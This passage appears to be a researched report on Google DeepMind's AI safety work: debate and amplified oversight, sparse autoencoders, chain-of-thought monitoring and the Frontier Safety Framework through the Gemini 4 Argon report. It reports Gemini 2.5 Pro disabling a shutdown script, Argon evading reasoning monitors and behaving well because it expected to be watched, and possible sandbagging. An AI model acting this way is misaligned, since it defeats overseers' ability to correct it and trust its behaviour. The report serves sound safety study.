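The events of August do not settle the matter either. Pichai and Hassabis did not name Dragan, but they mentioned few people below the most senior executives. Axios listed several people who were leaving with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to start a company, and The Straits Times named other departures from DeepMind. Dragan was on neither list. The lists were incomplete, but the press covered the resignations of Engels and Chughtai, who were less senior, so it would probably have covered her departure too. She had most likely not left Google by then, though she could have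 changed roles within the company without a public announcement.

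## The AGI alignment team under Rohin Shah

Researchers on Shah's team mostly chose their own projects, but they had to give him a convincing "theory of change" for each one, an account of how the work would make AI safer. For instance, someone who wanted to study how models represent lies might argue that the results would help developers detect a dishonest model.

Shah attributed half of the team's priorities to his own views. The rest depended on its members' skills and opinions, so he said there was no simple answer to how the team ranked one topic against another.

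### Roofshots and the advantages of a large laboratory

Shah preferred achievable projects, which he called "roofshots", to "moonshots" that aim for a breakthrough. He expected a steady series of roofshots to achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner. He thought a lot of simple or obvious work could make AI considerably safer if people saw the need for it in time and did it well. Roofshots could still be hard research, and he counted the team's work on debate among them.

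In its job advertisement of February 2025, Google DeepMind described two kinds of work that Shah favoured:

- Research that the laboratory would clearly want to put into practice at some point, even if not yet.
- Research that needs a large laboratory, because it takes a great deal of computing power, access to the best models' internal weights, or confidential knowledge of current methods.

Shah had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, because its researchers could do most things better than other groups. He still rated the team's researchers highly, but he had come to believe that plenty of important work met his two criteria, and that work that didn't meet them was not much more important.

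When someone wanted to do research that met neither, Shah was likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. About ten team members did a lot of mentoring. In the year before the advertisement, they supervised roughly 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

A lack of computing power did not hold back any of the team's projects in early 2025. Shah expected that, for increases below 25%, adding staff would have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of computing power. Every project therefore took up scarce staff who could have worked on another one.

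In 2024 AGI Alignment's two main research bets were interpretability and amplified oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### How debate is supposed to work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that amplified oversight should give a model feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the model's output and had unlimited time to reflect on them. The paper compares judging a model's output to rating a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A human player who sees a strange move may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or a mistake.

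Debate, the method Irving had brought to DeepMind, uses a second copy of the model to explain what the person would miss. For example, developers could use it to check a long computer program:

1. A person asks whether the program has a security flaw.
2. One copy of the model argues that it does, and another argues that it does not.
3. Over several rounds, each copy answers the other's arguments and points out mistakes.
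4. The person reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Developers use the verdict to train the model, so that it becomes more likely to produce winning arguments.

The result depends heavily on the judge. If the judge often falls for persuasive falsehoods, the training will make the model better at deceiving people.

### The 2024 debate experiments

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debates helped a weaker judge find the right answer. They did not train the debaters, so their experiments covered only the first four steps. They used language models instead of people as judges.

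The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to two possible answers. The study took about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who had three rounds and were told to keep each turn under 150 words. For every turn, the model drafted four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

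For three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. They could quote from it, and a tool showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. In theory, debate should work almost as well as giving the judge the article, since either debater can quote whatever passage settles the question.

In practice it did significantly worse. Every judge model was most accurate when it just read the article. Debate helped the three stronger judges compared with answering without the article, but it did not help Gemma 7B.

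On the other datasets, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so debate could help only if the debaters reasoned better or knew more. Five of these datasets used text alone, with questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the judge answer unaided:

| Judge | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
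| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate really made no difference. Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. On the ninth dataset, which combined text and images, debate again made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

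Judges were more accurate across the tasks with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy was a weak baseline, however, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

They also ran a more realistic comparison, in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were much more likely to notice its wrong answers in a debate than in a consultancy, but also somewhat more likely to reject its correct ones. That may be an acceptable trade-off in training, where the main danger is rewarding mistakes that the supervisor cannot see.

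### Stronger debaters and weak judges

For debate to remain useful as AI improves, stronger debaters need to make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues measured the debaters' strength with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with this probability:

P(first debater wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500)]

A debater rated 100 points higher than their opponent has about a 61% chance of winning. The researchers found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but the effect was small and appeared mainly when the judge could not see the article. Arguing for the correct answer was also usually easier than arguing for the wrong one, which is necessary for debate to work.

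The arguments seem to have been better than the judging. The researchers read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use this. The other 12 came from a dataset about common misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous.

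Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary post-training was partly responsible. Developers train models to answer questions, but rarely to judge arguments between two other models. Human judges might therefore do better, and the earlier *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives some support for this. People in that study chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between humans, compared with 74% after hearing from one human consultant. But when AI models supplied the arguments, debate had no advantage (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy).

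More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct mistaken judgments. If this holds generally, the 2024 experiments may have underestimated how much debate would help a human supervisor.

Training the debaters might also help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with an earlier version of them. However, the judge did almost as well when it read arguments for both answers from models that could not see each other's case. The improvement therefore may not have come from rebuttals, which are supposed to be how debate exposes lies.

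After the 2024 experiments, Shah's team planned to train its judge models to behave more like human judges and then train the debaters. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar reported that the amplified oversight group was putting most of its effort into debate experiments, but the group had not published them.

The team had published more theory on a remaining problem, the long, false arguments that defeated honest debaters in Barnes's experiment. In a new protocol called prover-estimator debate, the second debater, the estimator, judges how likely each part of the argument is to be true and does not have to find the mistake. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being correct. To object, the dishonest debater must show which estimate is unreasonable, which it cannot do if it has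 hidden the mistake too well to locate it.

The group also studied simpler ways to help human judges. When people checked facts in AI answers, evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced their accuracy.

In another method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), developers reward each action according to whether the overseer expects it to be useful, and give it no credit for rewards from later steps. The overseer therefore does not have to detect every trick. In Dragan's example of the coding assistant, hiding a vulnerability helps the assistant only later, when it can release code without oversight. Under MONA, that later success would not reinforce the decision to hide it. The assistant could still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer could see in advance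 why they were worthwhile.

### Sparse autoencoders

The interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, tried to check models by examining their internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record them all, but a single number may help represent many unrelated concepts, so the list is very hard to interpret.

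A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that tries to turn this list into something people can understand. It works in three steps:

1. The SAE takes the activations from one place in the model.
2. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which nearly all are zero.
3. It uses the few active latents to reconstruct the original activations.

During training, developers minimize a loss of roughly this form:

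loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (amount of latent activity)

The number λ determines how strongly training favours using few latents. Researchers hoped that each latent would then match one concept. For example, one might activate when a text mentions medicine, and another when a user asks for something illegal. With a complete set of such latents, researchers could look for signs that a model was planning to deceive them.

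In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The team developed new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for outside researchers to use on Google's open Gemma 2 models. It judged its designs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents, which was easy to measure but did not show whether an SAE was useful.

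### A practical test of SAEs

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user wants a model to help cause harm. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools for this. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the request as harmful.

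The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful instruction contained. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training.

They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used only a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to pick up on accidental features of the training data. The results were mostly the opposite:

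- The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples.
- A classifier that used one SAE latent could not even fit the training data.
- A classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost information relevant to harmful intent.

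SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in their data. Harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods can find this sort of problem too. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were also co-authors.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the harmful-intent test was a poor way to judge SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that worked better on unfamiliar examples. He thought the result was evidence about the limits of interpretability in general on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

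Nanda replied that this test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed on several other practical tasks, researchers kept finding technical faults in them, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also thought the size of the gap mattered, and would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. His reply is a stronger case than the single experiment for giving SAEs less priority, though it does not show that they are useless. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help researchers investigate strange behaviour without knowing what to look for.

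### From methods to problems

The team gave SAEs lower priority and changed how it chose its research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to understand a network's internal workings completely. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of that goal was probably dead.

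In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the new approach as research grounded in problems that people can test on today's models. The team would first choose an important safety problem and then find a "proxy task", a smaller task that gives a measurable sign of progress. It would try simple methods first, even those that had nothing to do with a model's internals. In exploratory work, the team aimed to find out within two weeks whether an idea was promising.

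One investigation began when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to be trying to preserve itself. Researchers had given it a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown.

The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

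The team later thought it had made significant tactical errors in its work on SAEs, and would have learned faster by using practical tasks from the start. It credited Shah with being right about many of these points long before the rest of the team. His colleagues still spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which fits his description of a team whose members mostly chose their own work.

Some people outside the team thought it had given up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who ask for a theory of change in advance may miss the most important discoveries, and gave the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter worried that much of the AI safety field was no longer even trying to solve misalignment.

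Shah appears to have replied that most progress in the world comes from smaller steps, and that these can reduce the risk substantially. The two sides disagree about whether making advanced AI safe requires a deep theory of intelligence. If it does, even a long series of smaller steps will not be enough. The interpretability team accepted that some researchers should keep working on basic science, but thought too many were already drawn to it.

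### The April 2025 paper

By August 2024 the team had recognized that its main bets were not a complete plan. Even perfect oversight during training would not guarantee that a model behaved well in unfamiliar situations. The team responded with *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose authors included ASAT's four leaders and Legg.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas, much as Dragan had in her October 2024 talk. They focus on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without knowing it, because they think ordinary safety engineering can make severe accidents unlikely. They also leave out structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, because one developer can do little about them.

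For misuse, the plan is to stop dangerous users from accessing dangerous capabilities, mainly through the Frontier Safety Framework. The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the right goals. They use amplified oversight to judge its behaviour, and look for unusual situations in which it needs more training. In case this fails, they also treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company. They limit what it can access, record what it does and monitor it for suspicious actions. A monitor that uses little compute can check everything and pass the most worrying cases to a more capable one.

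Interpretability is one of several "enablers" that could strengthen both lines of defence, for example by showing whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning. Shah and colleagues say it is still too immature to do this.

Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they think it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They therefore prefer methods that developers could add quickly to current training. They also expect progress to be roughly continuous, so that somewhat more computing power and research effort should not suddenly produce a vastly more capable system. The plan relies heavily on this assumption, which allows the team to test its methods on each generation of models and leave superintelligence for later. If capabilities jumped instead, the tests might come too late.

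The final part of the plan is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For misalignment, developers might argue that:

- the model is not capable of causing severe harm, even if it tried;
- their monitoring would catch harmful actions in time;
- its training gave it the right goals;
- they understand its internal workings well enough to rule out harmful behaviour.

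In April 2025 the first argument still applied to current models, but Shah and colleagues warned that it might soon stop applying. They were still far from being able to make the last argument. They call the approach a research agenda rather than a solution, and say that governance is at least as important, partly because one careful developer cannot prevent misuse if others release less secure models.

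### Monitoring models' reasoning

Monitoring was the biggest change in the team's plans for 2025. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs of a harmful plan.

Shah and Farquhar accept that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it actually does, but say this happens mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. They argue that a model needs the text to succeed on tasks that take a lot of reasoning, so the text should contain useful evidence. The team supported this argument with experiments. It also studied how the written reasoning of future models might stop providing this evidence, for instance if they did more of their reasoning internally instead of in words.

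Shah and Farquhar believe that their work helped persuade the industry to keep models' reasoning readable, though they note that many other organizations co-authored the main position paper on the subject.

### Goals for 2025

In the February 2025 advertisement, Shah listed six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of the year. He guessed it would achieve four or five of them, at least in spirit. The table compares these goals with what the team had reported by July 2026.

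| Goal | Reported work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for AGI safety that goes beyond the Frontier Safety Framework | The April 2025 paper | Met |
| Develop protections against misuse and sketch a safety case based on them | Protections in use for Gemini; an outline of misuse safety cases in the April 2025 paper | Partly met; readiness of the safety case cannot be judged |
| Create more tests and monitors for deceptive models, and sketch a safety case based on monitoring | Tests of stealth and situational awareness; monitors for AI agents used inside Google | Tests and monitors met; safety case cannot be judged |
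| Study models' written reasoning and how monitoring it might fail | Several papers and a joint position paper | Met |
| Show that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task | Experiments under way but unpublished | Not shown publicly |
| Prepare protections that use a model's internals and outperform those that use only its behaviour | Probes in use for Gemini | Probably met |

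Shah and Farquhar do not say when the team finished most of this work, so some of it may have missed the deadline. The two safety cases are hard to assess because Shah wanted sketches that the team could quickly complete once a model became dangerous. The April 2025 paper explains what such arguments would involve, but outsiders cannot tell how close the team is to having one ready.

The goal for protections based on a model's internals grew out of the same line of research as the disappointing SAE results. Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well linear probes worked and suggested using them as cheap monitors. The interpretability team later helped add probes to Gemini's protections against misuse. Shah had said such methods only needed to be faster or cheaper than the alternatives. Google's decision to use probes suggests they met this standard, although Shah and Farquhar give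 no comparison.

If the two mixed results count as successes in spirit, the team achieved five of its six goals, as Shah had guessed it might. The exception is debate, for which there is no published result. This does not mean that the experiments failed, since they may be unfinished or confidential.

Research elsewhere suggests that the goal was within reach but hard to meet convincingly. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to check 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. About 93% of the answers accepted through debate were correct, compared with about 55% of those accepted by a single AI judge. But debate used up to 25 model calls for each answer, while the single judge used one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate was no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of model answers. To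 meet Shah's goal, the team would need to show that debate still does better when the alternative uses the same amount of computation.

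## Frontier Safety and the Frontier Safety Framework

Frontier Safety's job was to anticipate powerful capabilities in Google's most advanced models, test for them and help the company prepare. In 2024 the team concentrated on misuse, but it had also started to work on misalignment.

### Early tests of dangerous capabilities

DeepMind's researchers had set out the basic principles of this testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They put them into practice in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

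- persuasion and deception, for example whether a model can talk someone into a false belief;
- cybersecurity, including whether it can break into a computer system;
- self-proliferation, or whether it could obtain money and computing power and run copies of itself;
- self-reasoning, or whether it can reason about its own situation and change how it operates.

The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities in these models, but they did report early warning signs.

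Tests like these measure what a model can do when someone pushes it hard, not how it usually behaves. A chatbot that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and a user who gets around the refusal would get the code. When a model does poorly on a test, the result is less reassuring the less effort the testers made, because a criminal might spend more time on the model than they did.

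Frontier Safety later tested Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was a special case because Google published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once people have downloaded a model, Google can't monitor how they use it or take it back, so it has to find any dangerous capability before release.

In August 2024, ASAT's researchers described their own set of dangerous capability tests as the broadest anyone had published, and said other organizations had drawn on it.

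### Why a research team wrote a policy for Google

Google published the first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 17 May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already had one.

All three policies were based on the idea that a developer should add stronger protections as its models become more capable. Google's situation was more complicated than the other two companies' because, as ASAT's researchers pointed out, Google used its language models in many places, not just in one chatbot and one service for outside programmers. If a new Gemini model could help someone write a computer virus, a filter in the Gemini app would not protect a different product that used the same model. DeepMind could not solve this alone, so the framework had to apply to all of Google.

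The researchers were pleased that their "small team" had led Google's strategy on this, but did not explain why the team had that role. The most likely reason is that a capability threshold is useful only if someone can test for it, and Frontier Safety ran the tests. ASAT's leaders also included Dafoe, who specialized in governance.

### How the framework works for cyberattacks

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, the process works like this:

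1. Researchers work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and define the minimum capability it would need. This is the critical capability level (CCL). A model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
2. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, to catch models that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
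3. Before Google first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, testers run early warning evaluations. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker might add.
4. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan.
5. Google protects the model's weights against theft and tampering.
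6. Developers add safeguards to the product, and testers try to break them. Google then assesses the remaining risk. If the model has reached the CCL, this assessment must include a safety case.
7. Google releases the model only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Staff monitor how people use it and update the assessment if they learn something new.

Expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%, expected harm would rise by $200 million a year, even though the attack would probably not happen. Google's definition of the cyber CCL gives no figure for "severe". In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind acknowledged that real estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but it still considered them useful for deciding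 which scenarios deserve the most attention.

Alert thresholds are meant to give Google time to prepare before a model reaches a CCL. In 2024 a reader asked ASAT's researchers whether the company would have enough time, since vetting staff and securing a supply chain can be slow. Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the thresholds if models improve faster than expected. It can also adjust a threshold after a model crosses it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company override its own warning.

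Protecting the weights matters because a thief could remove the safeguards trained into the model. Google measures this protection on a scale from RAND, an American research organization. For the cyber CCL, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus defences against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. These may include background checks and a team that responds to break-ins at any hour. Google accepts that government hackers might want such a model, but it does not recommend a higher level. It argues that defenders can use AI too, and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

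Google recommends more security for models that could speed up AI research. It recommends security level 3 once a model has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Level 4 applies if a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Someone who stole that model could use it to build much more powerful ones.

Safeguards in the product can include training the model to refuse, checking users' identities and suspending accounts. When Google assesses the remaining risk, it may also consider what other companies offer. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but if every company used it, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of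 them.

### From version 1 to version 3.1

Google DeepMind has published four versions. The dates in the latest framework's change log match those on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels for CCLs; a section on deceptive alignment |
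| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; more on models that might resist human control; a fuller account of risk assessment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels; Security Level 2+; misalignment combined with AI research |

The first version had no separate section on misalignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists autonomy as one of its four areas. A model that can act on its own for a long time is more dangerous if it has the wrong goal, but autonomy is a capability and does not show what the model will use it for.

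Version 2 dealt with the problem more directly. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, it covered misuse and also discussed how to detect and monitor "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing something else. By then, Google DeepMind had also made the framework part of how it evaluated new models such as Gemini 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

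The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) expanded to cover cases in which models might resist people's attempts to control them or shut them down, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures.

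The new CCL for harmful manipulation covered models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do when the stakes are high. An example might be a chatbot that, over weeks of conversation, persuaded many voters to distrust a fair election. Google still considers this CCL exploratory because researchers have only begun to study manipulation as a severe risk.

Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for risks that are significant but not yet severe. Google has set one for CBRN threats and one for misalignment. The misalignment TCL covers situational awareness, which is a model's ability to find out and use details of where it is running, and stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at both that, without further protections, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine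 human control.

The coding assistant in Dragan's talk would need both to carry out its attack, and it could do so even if Google never released it to the public. For this reason, once a model reaches the TCL, Google periodically assesses the risk from high-risk uses inside the company as well as from public use. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

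These changes brought the framework closer to the misalignment research of Shah's team. They also gave Google a reason to act before a misaligned model could do severe damage. But the threshold still depends on capabilities, so a model can reach it without having bad goals. Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

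### The dispute over commitments

Critics of the first version complained that it contained no commitments. Google had described the dangers it would look for and the protections it might use, but had not promised to take particular steps.

ASAT's researchers agreed in August 2024 that this was accurate. They explained that the science was at an early stage and that best practices would change. They argued that what ultimately mattered was whether developers did the work. They had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and reported the results, which they thought were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They were still working out which protections each CCL should require.

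This was a fair reply in 2024. If Google had promised to stop a release whenever a model failed a particular test, a poor test could have blocked a safe model or let a dangerous one through. But the reply holds only if Google keeps running the tests and outsiders can see the results.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international meetings. In Seoul, for example, it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before its release. Later that month, Google published a model card, a short document about a model's abilities and safety.

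If the spokesperson was right, the testers had done their work, but for several weeks the public had to take Google's word for it. The delay shows why critics wanted more than the researchers' assurance that the work was being done. But Google published late despite explicit promises about transparency, so adding commitments to the framework might not have prevented the delay.

Later versions are more specific about procedure. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a CCL only after its governance body reviews a safety case. It also reviews the framework at least once a year. These are commitments in the sense that outsiders could criticize Google for breaking them.

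The substantive commitments are weaker. The framework recommends Level 2+ security, but Google can use less if it considers the existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies use for similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, nonetheless describes the update as committing the company to a higher standard of security against misuse. A model that has reached a misuse CCL can also stay in development without the safeguards required for release, as long as its weights are secure enough.

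If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities, but it gives no deadline for doing so.

It is also unclear who makes the final decision. The framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and Google DeepMind does not state whether either of its review councils approves safety cases.

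Google defends this flexibility by arguing that some protections will do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them. If three companies have equally dangerous models, for example, a thief will steal from the one with the weakest security. But each company could use the same argument to wait for the others. Google's position would be easier to defend if it named the protections it would use whatever its competitors did.

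### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, was a serious test of the cyber part of the framework. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported Google's claim that the model could find serious software flaws, confirm that they were real and repair them without human help. Google also said that Argon had found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed, in software used by hospitals around the world, and that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information.

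An attacker could use the same ability to find and exploit flaws. Google therefore released Argon in stages. It began with a group of trusted cybersecurity experts in its Fairwind Program, who, like Google's internal teams, received a version without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks. Other users would have to wait while Google strengthened its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse and had internal and external teams test them.

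The framework allows Google to release a model to a small number of trusted testers even after the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, if the governance body accepts the risk. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For its own employees, Google relies on measures such as background checks and limits on access.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It is 217 pages long, with a separate 14-page model card, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review in his newsletter, thezvi. The report covers each area of the framework, tests by outside organizations, and attempts to get past the model's safeguards.

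Google concluded that, without protections, it could not rule out that Argon was approaching three thresholds:

- the cyber CCL;
- the CBRN CCL, because of the biological information the model could provide;
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

This is not a finding that Argon had reached any of them, but it is more serious than the result for Gemini 1.5 two years earlier, when the researchers thought their tests ruled out extreme risk.

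Google also added three broader assessments, which covered how far AI had automated AI research at Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of its models, and how well aligned Argon was. Google DeepMind found that AI had automated some parts of its research, but people remained involved and the whole process had not become significantly faster. This suggests that Argon was below the CCL for accelerating AI research. Google bases this judgment partly on its own experience because it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to automate AI research.

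Google monitored both Argon's actions and its written reasoning, and a dedicated team responded to warnings. It avoided training the model on the monitors' verdicts, since the model might then learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Mowshowitz noted that Argon could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had an incentive to, but that doing so made it worse at hard tasks. This fits Shah and Farquhar's argument that models need to write down their reasoning on difficult problems.

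A harder problem is that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognize a test. In one case it decided against sabotaging a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well because it expects researchers to be watching may behave differently when it thinks they are not. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, a possibility the report discusses in its CBRN chapter. Mowshowitz thought the evidence on how much test awareness mattered was mixed.

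He welcomed the report's length but was frustrated that some scores came without enough information to interpret them. Google also changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. He saw this most clearly in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

His more basic concern was about "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thought they could work in a company with a strong safety culture, but would fail if managers only wanted to look careful. The decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seemed reasonable to him so far, though none of the three would commit to anything. Two years after the first version of the framework, Google was publishing far more evidence, but outsiders still had to trust its judgment about how to act on it.

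### Beyond the original team

The safeguards described in the Argon report require much more than a small research team could do alone. Google needs people who can filter requests while a model is in use, suspend accounts, decide who may join the Fairwind Program, and respond when an AI agent behaves suspiciously. Version 3.1 of the framework also involves legal and compliance staff. Frontier Safety designed the system and ran the early tests, but by 2026 it depended on many other parts of Google.

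Some of the testing had also spread to Helen King's Responsibility team, which tested models for CBRN risks. If the team moved to Global Affairs in September as planned, some of the people with this expertise were already outside DeepMind when the Argon report came out. The report is organized by type of risk, so it is hard to tell which team did which tests.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's public summary, appeared on 13 October. Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security researcher, and her involvement reflects how much of the work now concerned cyberattacks and the protection of models. The post also shows that Dragan was still working on Gemini's safety after the changes of August 2026, though her name on it does not prove she still led the whole organization.

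## Gemini Safety, Voices of All and the boundary with AGI research

Gemini Safety, the team in Dragan's organization that works on current models, deals mainly with harms well below the thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the harm a chatbot can do is of this kind. For example, it might give the wrong dose of a medicine, help someone in distress write a suicide note, or refuse to answer a harmless question about health.

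### What Gemini Safety does

A 2026 Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, describes the Gemini Safety team as "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models. Several Google products use the team's work, including the Gemini app, Search and the cloud service for outside developers.

In early 2025 the team was recruiting for four kinds of work, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*:

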